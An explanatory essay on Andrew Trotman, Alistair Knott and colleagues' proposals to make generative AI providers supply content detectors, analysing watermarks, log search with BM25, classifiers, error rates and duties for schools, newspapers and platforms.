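# Andrew Trotman and the proposal to require detection mechanisms for generative AI

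## Andrew Trotman and the 2023 proposal

In 2023, Andrew Trotman and eleven other researchers proposed a law requiring organisations to demonstrate a tool that reliably detects a general-purpose generative AI model's output before releasing the model to the public. After release, the organisation would have to offer the tool to everyone for free.

Trotman is a computer scientist at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. His field is information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant items in large collections, as search engines do. According to a profile by the University of Otago (2016), his early work was in computer animation, on the British digital library BioMedNet and on PubMedCentral, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. He began a PhD at Otago in 2002, submitted his thesis in 2006 and stayed on to teach. In 2015 eBay approached him at a conference, and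 he spent nearly a year and a half making its search engine faster before returning to Otago in 2016.

Trotman came to AI policy through a social media governance project at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. The project began in 2020, according to GPAI's *Social Media Governance project* (2025). Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led it, and Trotman took part as an invited specialist. He already knew Knott, with whom he had written a paper in 2011, according to his publication list at the University of Otago. Trotman seems to have published nothing on AI policy as sole author. The *Andrew Trotman* page in the dblp bibliography lists no such paper, and his solo work on AI, such as *An Artificial Intelligence Approach To Information Retrieval*, treats it as a technique for ranking search results.

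*State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), a GPAI report with sixteen authors, presented the group's proposal in July 2023. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), a journal article with twelve authors, presented a revised version that October. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI, co-authored both. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so neither text commits GPAI to the proposal.

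### Why a reader might need to know

The proposal concerns foundation models, the general-purpose generators that developers train on broad data, such as those behind ChatGPT and Midjourney. A generator is an AI model or system that produces text, images, audio or video, and its provider is the organisation that builds it and offers it to others.

Knott and colleagues argue that a reader judges a text differently once she knows that a machine wrote it, though they do not claim that human writing is better. A teacher marking an essay wants to find out how far the student has engaged with the material. An employer who has paid a contractor for a report wants to know how much work went into it. A content moderator at a social media company may suspect that a post belongs to a larger campaign, since generators can produce personalised messages in bulk. A patient reading a doctor's advice has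 reason to ask how thoroughly anyone checked it, since generators make errors and people tend to rely on them too much. In *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, the slides for a later talk, Knott traced the need for detection to two causes: generated content weakens the accountability of organisations such as universities and companies, and it lets individuals flood the channels people get their information from.

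In most of these cases the reader wants to know something about a person, such as what the student learned or how carefully the doctor checked. A detector is a tool that reports whether all or part of an item of content came from a generator. Its result doesn't settle what the reader wants to know, because a student can study a generated essay closely and a doctor can verify every line of a generated letter. Knowing the origin gives the reader a reason to ask more, but the reader still has to ask. Detection fits the moderator's case best, because the volume of machine text is part of the harm there.

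In July, Knott and colleagues justified the rule with reasons for particular domains and then added a general one, that people have a right to know whether content comes from a person or a machine. Anyone who takes machine text for a person's words is, they write, "fundamentally misled". They argue that human communication holds societies together and that nobody knows how consuming machine text on a large scale will affect it. Without detectors, the right to know would be difficult or impossible to enforce.

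By October, Knott and colleagues preferred a narrower argument, modelled on food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for particular products and kinds of sale, their need is strong enough to justify making producers disclose it. They argue that people in specific settings likewise have specific needs to know where content came from, and that these needs justify some expense for providers.

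The food-labelling argument is easier to defend than a general right to know. A general right has to hold even when the answer makes no difference to the reader, as with a machine-written weather summary. Anyone defending it also has to explain why readers have no matching right to know that a speechwriter wrote a politician's speech. Someone who argues from need can point to a harm in a particular setting, weigh it against the provider's costs, and drop the requirement where the harm is trivial.

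The narrower argument also supports less, because needs in schools would seem to justify duties only in schools, whereas the proposed rule covers public foundation models wherever their output is used. The July report seems to supply the missing step, which is that policies on AI content will vary greatly between contexts and a detector is useful in all of them. Since a provider cannot know where its output will be used, a general tool may be the only practical way to meet particular needs. The analogy with an ingredients list is still loose, because the list comes with the packet and states a fact, while the detection requirement is closer to making the manufacturer hand out test kits that return probabilities.

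### From undisclosed copies to a duty on providers

The argument that providers have a duty to meet the reader's need starts with the laws in force or in draft in 2023. California's BOT Act prohibits bots from posing as human to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's draft AI Act would have required chatbots to identify themselves to their users, and people who share deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to label them. None of these rules helps a reader who comes across a generated paragraph that someone has copied from a chatbot and posted without a label.

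This description of the gap is hard to fault, since a duty to disclose works only on people who comply with it. But a person determined to hide a text's origin will also try to defeat a detector. Detectors would mostly help catch people who copy without much thought or don't expect a check. That is probably a large group, but it may not include the people behind organised disinformation, whom the authors worry about most.

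The next claim is that telling human from machine by content alone gets harder as generators improve, because better generators leave fewer telltale patterns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had described the limiting case in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on its early language model GPT-2. A perfect generator would mimic the true distribution of human text, so a content-based detector would have nothing to find. They also found that a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%.

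A limit argument does not show how soon the limit will be reached, and the authors' expectation of a rapid decline looks too strong. *Vice-Chancellor's Welcome Email Returns 100% AI Prediction*, in the Otago student magazine Critic, puts the overall accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from content alone, at about 90%. GPTZero does worse on short texts, on mixed human and machine writing, and on text that someone has reworked to sound human.

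Yet 90% is too low for many of the intended uses. Suppose that 20 students in a class of 200 hand in generated essays, and that a detector correctly identifies 90% of the generated essays and 90% of the human-written ones. It catches 18 of the 20 generated essays and reports the other two as human-written, which are false negatives. It also reports the work of 18 of the 180 honest students as AI-generated, which are false positives, so half of the accusations are wrong. One New Zealand university left the AI detector in its Turnitin plagiarism software switched off for fear of false positives, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Robots at the gates*. A professor there did not want "even one student" to be wrongly suspected.

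Knott and colleagues infer from the weakness of content-only detection that developers must build the generator itself to support detection. The generator can place a watermark in its output, a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find. Alternatively, the provider can keep a private log of everything the generator produces and search it for whatever a user submits. Knott and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that only such measures can keep detection reliable as generators improve.

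"Only" goes too far, since people can also certify what humans make. Trotman and his co-authors mention authentication of human origin as a possible later addition. Provenance metadata, signed information attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it has changed, can do this for a photograph. It is less useful for text, because copying a paragraph leaves the metadata behind.

Watermarks and logs cover only the generators whose providers cooperate. A match can be strong evidence that a given model produced a text, but the absence of a match means only that the tool found no trace of the participating models, which doesn't prove that a human wrote the text. Evaders can also run a watermarked text through a paraphrasing program, an attack that the proposal notes and predicts will become more common. The feasibility of watermarks, at least, is less in doubt than it was in 2023,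 since Anthropic and Google now place them in their models' text, according to the think tank CEPA.

The authors' last inference is that if reliable detection depends on how a generator is built, its builder is responsible for it. Ability alone does not create a duty, so the argument also depends on readers' needs and on some reason to think the burden on builders is moderate. With those premises added, it resembles reasoning in other areas of law, which often make whoever can most easily prevent a harm responsible for preventing it. In January 2025, the group's *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* added another reason: only the provider has the prompts, so only the provider can report how much of an item its human user contributed. The inference is weakest where providers give up control, for example by publishing a model's weights and letting anyone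 run or alter a copy.

### What the rule would require

In July the rule applied only to new, "state-of-the-art" models. The October paper extends it to any foundation model for public use. That is an improvement, since a model slightly behind the frontier can also write a passable student essay. If the law needs a further threshold, the authors suggest basing it on the realism of a model's output rather than the model's complexity, because developers can distil a small model from a large one. The rule excludes spell checkers, simple image editors and models that a client company uses only internally. The authors leave open whether the rule should apply to generators already in use, and whether it should cover code that developers share in public repositories.

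A business that builds a product by prompting someone else's foundation model would have no duty of its own, on the ground that the original provider's detector will still recognise the output. This keeps the number of regulated organisations small. The reasoning is sound for prompting but weaker for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised material. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection.

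Before releasing a model, the provider would have to show that its detector works on a sample of human and generated content that was not used to train the detector. The authors do not name a body to judge this demonstration. They want the detector to be reliable "in the current adversarial context", which suggests a standard that changes as evasion improves. But a test before release can measure reliability only against attacks known at the time. The authors do not specify whether a provider whose detector later fails must repair it or withdraw the model, which any statute would have to settle.

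Knott and colleagues want the law to require a reliable detection mechanism without naming a technique, so that it does not go out of date when a particular method does. The possible methods they list include statistical analysis of generated content, although their own argument implies that detectors using only the content are likely to fail. The demonstration would have to exclude such detectors, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on how strict the demonstration is.

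Free public access makes a detector easier to evade, because anyone can submit a text, reword it and submit it again until the detector stops flagging it. In July, Knott and colleagues proposed rate limits, which cap how often a user can query the tool. OpenAI had faced the same dilemma in 2019, when it published the code of its GPT-2 detector to help researchers while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

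The authors picture the detector's output as similar to a plagiarism report. For a short text, the tool would give a probability with a confidence interval, and for a very short one it might give no answer. For a longer text, it could mark the segments that probably came from a generator. If a document contains small machine suggestions throughout, the tool should classify it as human if they are sparse and as AI-generated if they are dense. The authors do not specify the threshold between sparse and dense, which matters because they expected in July that a large share of content would become a mixture of human and AI-generated text.

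Each provider's detector would recognise only that provider's output, so a reader who does not know which model to suspect needs a single tool that queries many detectors and combines their results. A company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the providers together could run it. Knott and colleagues think covering the most popular generators is enough, but they do not discuss how errors accumulate. Suppose that ten independent detectors each flag 1% of human texts by mistake. The chance that at least one flags a given human text is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each detector's rate would have to stay near 0.1% to bring the combined rate down to 1%, so a detector could look reliable in its own demonstration and still contribute to an unreliable tool.

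The provider would pay for all this. The authors suggest that advertising could bring in revenue, that small companies could build on open-source detectors, and that governments could fund research. They weigh the expense against the burdens of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking work. They add that providers need detectors anyway, because a generator repeatedly retrained on its own output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. A private detector would meet that need, though. In July the authors accepted that not all companies would supply a detector voluntarily, and they wanted an international agreement to support the rule because countries as well as companies compete over AI.

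The biggest gap in the proposal is the meaning of "reliable". It leaves acceptable error rates to the interpretation of the law, since technology and methods of attack will change. That is reasonable as drafting, but it postpones a choice between users whose needs conflict. A teacher checking a single essay can tolerate some misses but needs a detector that almost never produces false positives, while a moderator who watches thousands of posts can tolerate a great many misses. In the GPT-2 work, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in the United States tried a detector called GROVER on text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. It missed most of the machine text but was right about human text nearly 100% of the time. Solaiman and colleagues point out that with such a detector, flags on even one or two percent of an actor's output would be grounds for reasonable suspicion. The detector would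 be almost useless to the teacher, however, because it misses most machine text. A workable standard would need separate ceilings for false positives and false negatives, and probably a minimum length of text.

### GPT-2 as a precedent

In July the authors offered one precedent for their proposal, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news or spam. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, and meanwhile studied misuse and detection with outside partners. In a Cornell study, people rated news stories that the researchers had hand-picked from the larger versions' output about as credible as real New York Times articles.

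Knott and colleagues cite two accuracy figures for automatic detection: one that fell to 74% when someone had adapted the full GPT-2 to a particular subject area, and one of about 95% for texts some 200 words long. OpenAI's own account differs. It reports 74% for the full model without customisation and 76% after customisation, using a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. OpenAI achieved about 95% with a stronger detector, which it made by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, and tested on passages of roughly 350 words. Because the detectors differed, the gap between 74% and 95% does not show the effect of length alone. Length did matter, since the stronger detector passed 90% accuracy at about 70 words.

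It is debatable how far this counts as a precedent. The authors concede that OpenAI never made release conditional on a detector, but they think its detection results were "strongly implicit" in the decision to release. Solaiman and colleagues give other reasons, including minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits they had seen and what they had learned from partners. They also note that outsiders could replicate the model anyway. Still, the episode shows that a provider can hold back a model for nine months while it studies detection. OpenAI published no comparable account for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the July authors wanted a formal process restored.

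GPT-2 might not have passed the test they proposed. OpenAI would have had to argue that a detector that erred on one text in twenty was reliable enough, even though its own researchers declined to draw strong conclusions about automated detection. The researchers expected platforms to keep relying heavily on other signals, such as how long a user took to write a text and how many accounts shared an internet address.

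## Detecting AI text by searching a log of a model's output

In October 2023, Knott and colleagues listed several detection methods and felt that one of them, searching a provider's private log, "needs more attention". They described a plagiarism detector as essentially an information-retrieval device and noted that the companies with the leading generators also have great expertise in search. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) still considered logging promising but less studied than watermarking.

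The main advantage of a log search over a classifier is that it does not depend on machine prose differing from human prose. It only has to establish whether the provider's model has already produced the text, or something close to it. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed the method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They argue that it is not subject to an impossibility proof by Sadasivan and colleagues, according to which even the best detector gets closer to guessing as machine text becomes more like human text. The proof covers only detectors that judge the text itself.

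### How the search works

The provider logs and indexes each output as the model produces it. When a user submits a text, the provider finds the closest logged output and reports a match if the similarity score between the two exceeds a threshold. An exact copy gets the maximum score, and a reworded copy gets a lower one. Lowering the threshold detects more reworded text but also flags more human texts that resemble something in the log.

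Comparing the text with every stored output would be slow, so search engines use an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word appears, and it also records how often the word occurs in each output. To look up a passage about glaciers and moraines, the engine reads the lists for those words and skips the millions of outputs that contain neither.

BM25, a standard formula for ranking by words, then scores each output D against the submitted text Q:

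score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in Q. Here f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in D, |D| is the length of D in words, and L is the average length of an output in the log. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. The constant b, usually about 0.75, controls how far the formula discounts long outputs. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is

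IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

where N is the number of outputs in the log and n is the number that contain t. In a log of a million outputs, a word that occurs in 990,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.01, while a word that occurs in 500 gets about 7.6. A shared "moraine" thus counts for hundreds of times as much as a shared "the".

BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so Krishna and colleagues use the formula only to find the best match. They then compute a score between 0 and 1 from the words the two texts share.

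A search engine can also match texts by meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search engine then scores the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This can match "the physician arrived behind schedule" with "the doctor was late", although they share only the word "the". It can also match essays by two students who independently made the same points about the same novel, which would be a false positive in a detector.

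### The founding experiment

Krishna and colleagues had three language models, the largest being GPT-3.5, continue Wikipedia passages and answer questions from a Reddit forum. Each output was about 300 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words). The researchers built another model to reword the outputs and ran several detectors on the text before and after rewording. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human-written texts.

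The table gives the share of AI texts that each method detected, before and after the heaviest rewording. The log held 3,000 of the model's outputs.

| Method | GPT-2, answers | GPT-3.5, answers | GPT-3.5, Wikipedia continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search with BM25 | 100% → 97.8% | 100% → 96.2% | 100% → 37.4% |
| Watermark | 100% → 55.8% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% → 32.7% | 40.5% → 38.1% | 30.0% → 15.6% |
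| DetectGPT, a statistical detector | 74.9% → 7.6% | 1.0% → 0.0% | 2.0% → 0.0% |

The 37.4% detection rate is a serious exception. GPT-3.5 may have learned many of the Wikipedia articles in training. The real continuations would then have resembled its outputs and raised the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1%. The rewording also changed the meaning more often in this test than in the question-answering one. Matching by meaning did somewhat better here, at 49.5%, but did worse than BM25 with the other models and tasks. Plain word matching probably works so well because reworded text tends to keep names, numbers and technical terms.

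Krishna and colleagues ran a larger test with two logs of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of Project Gutenberg books and one in the style of Wikipedia. BM25 found 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the reworded Wikipedia passages, again with a 1% false positive rate. With a million outputs in the log, the rates had been 98.3% and 90.0%.

These are good results, but Krishna and colleagues think a 1% error rate is probably too high for practical use, and Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, takes the same view for spam filtering and education. The logs were also small by commercial standards. Krishna and colleagues point out that probably only a provider could run the experiment on a billion outputs, and no provider seems to have published such a test. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists storing outputs and searching them by meaning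 among the effective defences against rewording, but it bases this on earlier research.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a less favourable result, from a test in which repeated rewording cut the accuracy of log search by 75%. It is unclear whether the search failed to recognise texts that still meant the same or the rewording had destroyed their meaning. If the meaning was lost, it is debatable whether a detector should have found a match.

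### Logs, watermarks and classifiers

A typical text watermark marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, by a secret rule that depends on the preceding word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. The detector counts them. In a text of T words that has no watermark, about half should be green, so the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where G is the number of green words. For 130 green words out of 200, z is about 4.2. That just exceeds the threshold of 4 that the watermark's inventors recommend, which ordinary text should pass by chance fewer than 3 times in 100,000. If rewording reduces the count to 115, z drops to 2.1 and the detector reports nothing.

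A long text can lose much of its watermark and remain detectable, because the evidence accumulates with length. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked passages to remove the watermark, and offered prizes for the best attempts. On average, the detector still clearly recognised the text after 800 tokens. Log search equalled or beat the watermark when a program did the rewording, but the watermark did better when AI text made up only a quarter or a tenth of a longer document.

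Newer watermarks tie the hidden pattern to the meaning of a passage instead of its individual words. In tests reported in *PASA* (2026), one such watermark was nearly perfect on unaltered text and held up best under rewording, while standard word-based watermarks degraded substantially. Withstanding edits matters for honest users too because, as *SAMark* (2026) notes, people rarely keep AI text unchanged; they shorten it or adapt it to their own style.

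Rewording affects statistical detectors less predictably. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports a test of a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on human and machine documents. When both were reworded, the chance that it ranked a random machine text above a random human one fell from 95% to 81%, because the rewording program had overwritten traces of the original author. The figure was 96% when only the machine texts were reworded. Rewording makes text look more machine-like, which helps the detector as long as the human texts are unchanged.

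Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2023, when Krishna and colleagues found that detectors without a watermark or a log were generally ineffective. Three of those researchers later worked on *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which gave general-purpose models a single text and a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the study's co-authors, did about equally well. The leading models were weaker on prose that an AI had written or polished from a person's ideas, recognising about 77% to 81% of it in a smaller sample.

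A teacher therefore no longer needs a log to recognise unedited chatbot prose. The log's remaining advantage over a classifier, which relies on style, is that a match identifies a specific output and when it was produced. The provider can compare that output with the essay line by line, which would be very useful to a student who disputes an accusation.

### What happens as the log grows

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up 5 terabytes (TB), and that one search through it would take 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor. A busier service that produced a billion outputs a day, at 300 words per output and 6 bytes per word, would generate 1.8 TB a day, or about 657 TB a year, before compression. In 2016 Trotman told the University of Otago that his group hoped to index 25 TB or more on a machine that people could buy and take home. The busier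 service's log would reach 25 TB in two weeks. But even a year's log would be modest for a large provider, since Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at over 100,000 TB.

Keeping false positives down is harder than storing the text. Suppose that an unrelated stored output passes the threshold with a probability of one in a trillion, independently of all the others. The chance that a human-written text falsely matches something in one day's log is then

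1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.1%

In a search of a year's log of 365 billion outputs, the chance that at least one unrelated output passes the threshold is about 31%. To bring that chance back to 0.1%, the provider would have to tighten the threshold until an unrelated output passed only about 2.7 times in a quadrillion comparisons. A tighter threshold also misses more reworded text.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A log will contain thousands of similar outputs about the causes of the First World War, so a human essay on that subject has a much higher risk of a false match than one about a village's drainage. The kind of text also mattered in the original experiment, where a 15-fold increase in the log lowered detection by one percentage point for books but almost ten for Wikipedia. If every further 15-fold increase had the same effect, detection against the assumed year's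 log would be about 94% for the books and 45% for Wikipedia. This extrapolation is crude, and better search methods exist than the basic one used in the experiment, but the range is too wide to call log search reliable at that scale without a test.

The provider can also search less of the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher restrict the search to the period when students had the assignment. In the example above, a two-week window lowers the chance of a false match from 31% to 1.4%.

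Much of Trotman's research concerns making large searches efficient. His publication list at the University of Otago includes papers on BM25, on compressing indexes and on "score-at-a-time" query evaluation. Compression saves time as well as space, because a smaller index can be read from disc faster. Score-at-a-time evaluation processes first the index entries that add most to any output's score, so the engine can stop early with a good approximate ranking. This should suit a detector, which needs only the closest match. The 2023 paper's remarks on logging may have come from Trotman, but this is an inference, because the paper does not attribute them to anyone and another co-author, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also specialises in information retrieval.

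### Objections to keeping a log

A log of everything people have asked a chatbot to write would contain medical letters, legal drafts and messages to partners. Even a tool that returns only yes or no reveals some of this, because someone who can guess the wording of a letter can check whether the chatbot wrote it. Krishna and colleagues suggest removing private details, limiting the number of queries and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers. Restricting access would probably help most, but it conflicts with the detection requirement, which would open the tool to everyone. Searching the logs also affects the privacy of the people whose texts are checked, since a teacher who wants to search ten providers' logs has to send the student's essay to ten companies.

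EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a user who exercised it could also erase the evidence needed for detection. Krishna and colleagues think that detection justifies temporarily overriding such requests, and they note that OpenAI already kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse. That practice is a better precedent for a short retention period than for a permanent archive. Thirty days would be long enough to check many student essays, but not to settle a dispute about a report written a year earlier.

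Searching a log often misses short texts. In the founding experiment, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when given only 20 tokens, and its performance levelled off at around 50. The search can also wrongly flag famous texts. Once a chatbot has recited the Gettysburg Address, the log contains it, and the detector will attribute Lincoln's speech to the chatbot. Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data as well, since a text that appears in both places is probably a quotation. Fixed wording is also a problem for watermarks. Srinivasan points out that a model has little freedom when it writes correct code and none when it reproduces the Declaration of Independence, which leaves little or no room to embed a pattern.

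Texts written partly by people are a bigger problem. The overlap score that Krishna and colleagues use is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the submitted text's words that appear in the stored output, and the share of the output's words that appear in the submitted text. If a student hands in an unaltered half of an output, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the score is only 0.67. If a 100-word output sits unchanged in a 1,000-word essay, the score is about 0.18, ignoring words that match by chance. This probably explains why their search missed 14% of unaltered half-outputs in a log of two million, and why the watermark did better in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test with mixed documents. Searching passage by passage would help, but each extra search adds another chance of a false match.

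A log can also incriminate someone who did write the text. If a student pastes in her own essay and asks for better punctuation, the log records a nearly identical version as the model's output. The provider can recognise the essay as hers only by comparing the output with her prompt, so it would have to store prompts too, which would further reduce privacy. Mixed authorship is also a problem for classifiers. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely label human essays as "AI", but their false positive rates rise considerably when a "mixed" label also counts as AI use.

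Users may try to evade detection by revising a text and resubmitting it until it passes. This is harder with a log than with a classifier that anyone can run at home, because only the provider has the log. The provider receives every query and can block an account that keeps submitting versions of the same text. An aggregator that forwards queries to many providers would weaken this protection unless it policed its own users.

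Logging can't detect text from models that people run on their own machines, because that text never reaches a central log. Watermarks have much the same gap, since the software that runs the model usually adds them. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues could point out in response that most major providers kept their models behind their own services, but this response becomes less convincing as downloadable models improve. A classifier can at least examine text from these models without the developer's help. In 2024 Knott and colleagues suggested that combining detection methods would be particularly effective, and downloadable models are a strong reason to use a classifier alongside any log.

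## Who should have to use detectors: the 2024 follow-up

The 2023 rule would have made detectors available to everyone without requiring anyone to use them. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, published in September 2024, Knott, Trotman and fifteen others expect an arms race in which evaders are sometimes ahead, and they ask who should have to use a detector whenever a reliable one exists.

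The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had an internal detector for ChatGPT's text that was "99.9% effective" on long enough passages, and had spent two years debating whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not. The authors write that, if the report is true, it shows why a rule requiring detection should apply to all providers.

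### Schools and employers

Knott and colleagues think competition will lead schools, universities and many companies to adopt reliable detectors without being legally required to, since a university has to vouch for its graduates and a firm for its reports. When a detector flags an essay, they picture the teacher talking with the student and asking questions to find out whether the student understands it.

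New Zealand's universities offer a partial test of this prediction. Massey University's *How should teachers consider AI in assessment?* reports that the university ran about 85,000 pieces of work through Turnitin's AI detector in one semester. By September 2025 it had stopped because it considered detection unreliable, according to RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025). Auckland and Knott's own university, Victoria, did not use detectors either, but Waikato and Lincoln did. Launch Base Africa's *The Glitch in the System* (2026) describes a similar move away from detectors in South Africa.

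This doesn't refute the authors, who predicted only that institutions would adopt reliable tools. But Massey had another reason. It lets students use AI in every assessment except those where the university can prevent it, such as oral and laboratory work, so even a perfect detector would be of little use.

A union representative told RNZ that some Massey staff used the detector score as a guideline, while others accused students whose score exceeded a certain percentage. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that detector scores do not meet the standard of proof for misconduct, the balance of probabilities. That is a good objection to accusing students on a score alone. It is a weaker objection to using a flag to start a conversation, as Knott and colleagues describe, although a student called in because of a false positive may not feel much difference.

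### Duties for newspapers, platforms and search engines

The authors base their case for making detectors mandatory on reputation. A newspaper that publishes careless machine text risks losing its readers' trust. A social media platform risks less, since it earns money from the size of its audience and, under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, is generally not liable for what users post. Its users also risk little because they can open new accounts.

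| Company | What the authors want it to do | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and broadcasters | Check everything they publish and flag AI content, which editors may still choose to run | A moral duty, which policymakers should consider putting into law |
| Social media platforms | Scan all posts, flag AI content, downrank users who post it in bulk for engagement and advertising revenue, let users opt out of seeing it, and report its volume | A legal duty |
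| Search engines | Flag or downrank AI-generated sites, withhold those with large amounts of undisclosed AI content, and report its volume | Policymakers monitor whether competition is enough, with reporting required |

Knott and colleagues presume that most newspapers and broadcasters publish AI content only by accident. That looks doubtful in New Zealand. AUT's *AI-assisted news common in NZ* reports that newsrooms there commonly use AI tools and do not disclose every use. Many editors there feel that "the ship has sailed" on labelling. An editor who knows that AI was used in an article doesn't need a detector, so in such newsrooms the duty to flag matters more than the duty to check. Knott and colleagues want a flag even on text that an editor has reviewed, because it is hard to know how closely anyone read it. They think stronger rules may be necessary for synthetic images and recordings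 that pass as real, and point to the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which tells outlets not to use such material.

Checking is more useful for outside contributions. In June 2026 the Sydney Morning Herald removed a professor's column urging students not to let AI do their thinking, according to InternetUA's *Подвійні стандарти. У Сіднеї викладачка написала колонку про шкоду ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Pangram classified the column as AI-generated only after it was published. The editor said that neither the professor nor her university had told the paper about the AI use. A routine check would probably have raised the question of AI use before the column ran.

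On social media, the authors would flag a single user's AI posts but leave them up unless they broke another rule. They would remove groups of accounts that one person or organisation runs to push AI content for a single goal. Some platforms already scan voluntarily. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Pinterest reads image metadata and also runs classifiers, and Medium has people review its detectors' positive results. Platforms therefore have stronger incentives to scan than the authors suggest, but the results are poor. Lockhart and Tessono (2025), in *Human or AI?*, conclude that the platforms' approach to labelling isn't working. Relying on users to disclose also seems unlikely to work, since *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that only 0.81% of authors complied with Medium's disclosure policy.

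Search engines get lighter treatment because they need their users' trust, though the authors worry that Google's dominance weakens its incentive to keep that trust. Their harshest penalty, removal from search results, is for sites that hide their use of AI, which gives honest sites a reason to disclose it. But this penalty conflicts with Google's stated policy of ranking pages by quality regardless of how they were produced, since an accurate and useful site could be removed for lacking a label.

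All these companies would also have to warn users when detection is not working, because readers may otherwise assume that a person wrote an unflagged post. The warning is sensible but hard to implement, because detection rarely fails all at once. A tool might handle long English articles well but miss short replies, in which case the warning would be permanent and people would stop noticing it. Successful evasion also looks to the platform like a fall in AI content, so the platform would have to keep testing its detector on fresh AI text to know that it had failed.

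### How many flags would be wrong

A hypothetical detector checks a million posts, catching 90% of AI posts and wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. If 20% of the posts are AI-generated, it flags 180,000 AI posts and 8,000 human ones, so about 4% of the flagged posts are human. If only 2% are AI-generated, it flags 18,000 AI posts and 9,800 human ones, and the human share rises to about 35%.

The same detector can therefore be trustworthy on one site and not on another. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* cites a Wired investigation that found that 7% of global news stories and 47% of Medium posts were AI-generated. At those rates, about 13% of the flagged news stories and 1% of the flagged Medium posts would have been written by humans.

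Knott and colleagues prioritize avoiding false positives, which damage the reputations of people whose work is flagged. In the 2% case, the platform would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, while still catching 90% of AI posts, to reduce the share of flagged posts written by humans to 5%. The best model in the 2026 test by Desai and colleagues met that standard on fully AI-generated texts, but a post of one or two sentences gives any detector much less text to analyze.

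Judging accounts is safer than judging individual posts. Suppose a platform downranks an account only if the detector flags at least 5 of its last 50 posts. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the platform would downrank about one human account in 7,000. But errors are often not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags someone's style will keep flagging it. Brendal Aformeziem argues in *Catching the wrong students* that detectors are unfair to international students in this way. Knott and colleagues want checks for such bias between demographic groups, and a downranking rule makes those checks essential.

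The reporting duty can tolerate a much worse detector. If d is the share of AI posts that the detector catches, f its false positive rate and r the share of all posts that it flags, then the true share of AI posts is

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the second example, the detector flags 2.78% of all posts, and the formula gives (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.02, the correct 2%. The platform would need to know d and f for its own posts, which it could estimate from samples of known origin. It could then publish a good estimate of how much AI content it carries without labelling anyone's post, so a legislator could start by requiring such estimates.

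### Does moderating AI text restrict free expression?

Knott and colleagues suggest that freedom of expression may apply differently to AI-generated content. In their example, Joe posts something that an AI system produced from scratch, and the platform moderates it. Joe distributed the content but did not express it, so it is unclear whether the platform has curtailed his expression. They say Joe has more rights the more he contributed, and they reserve strong measures for people who contributed little or nothing, particularly those who are anonymous.

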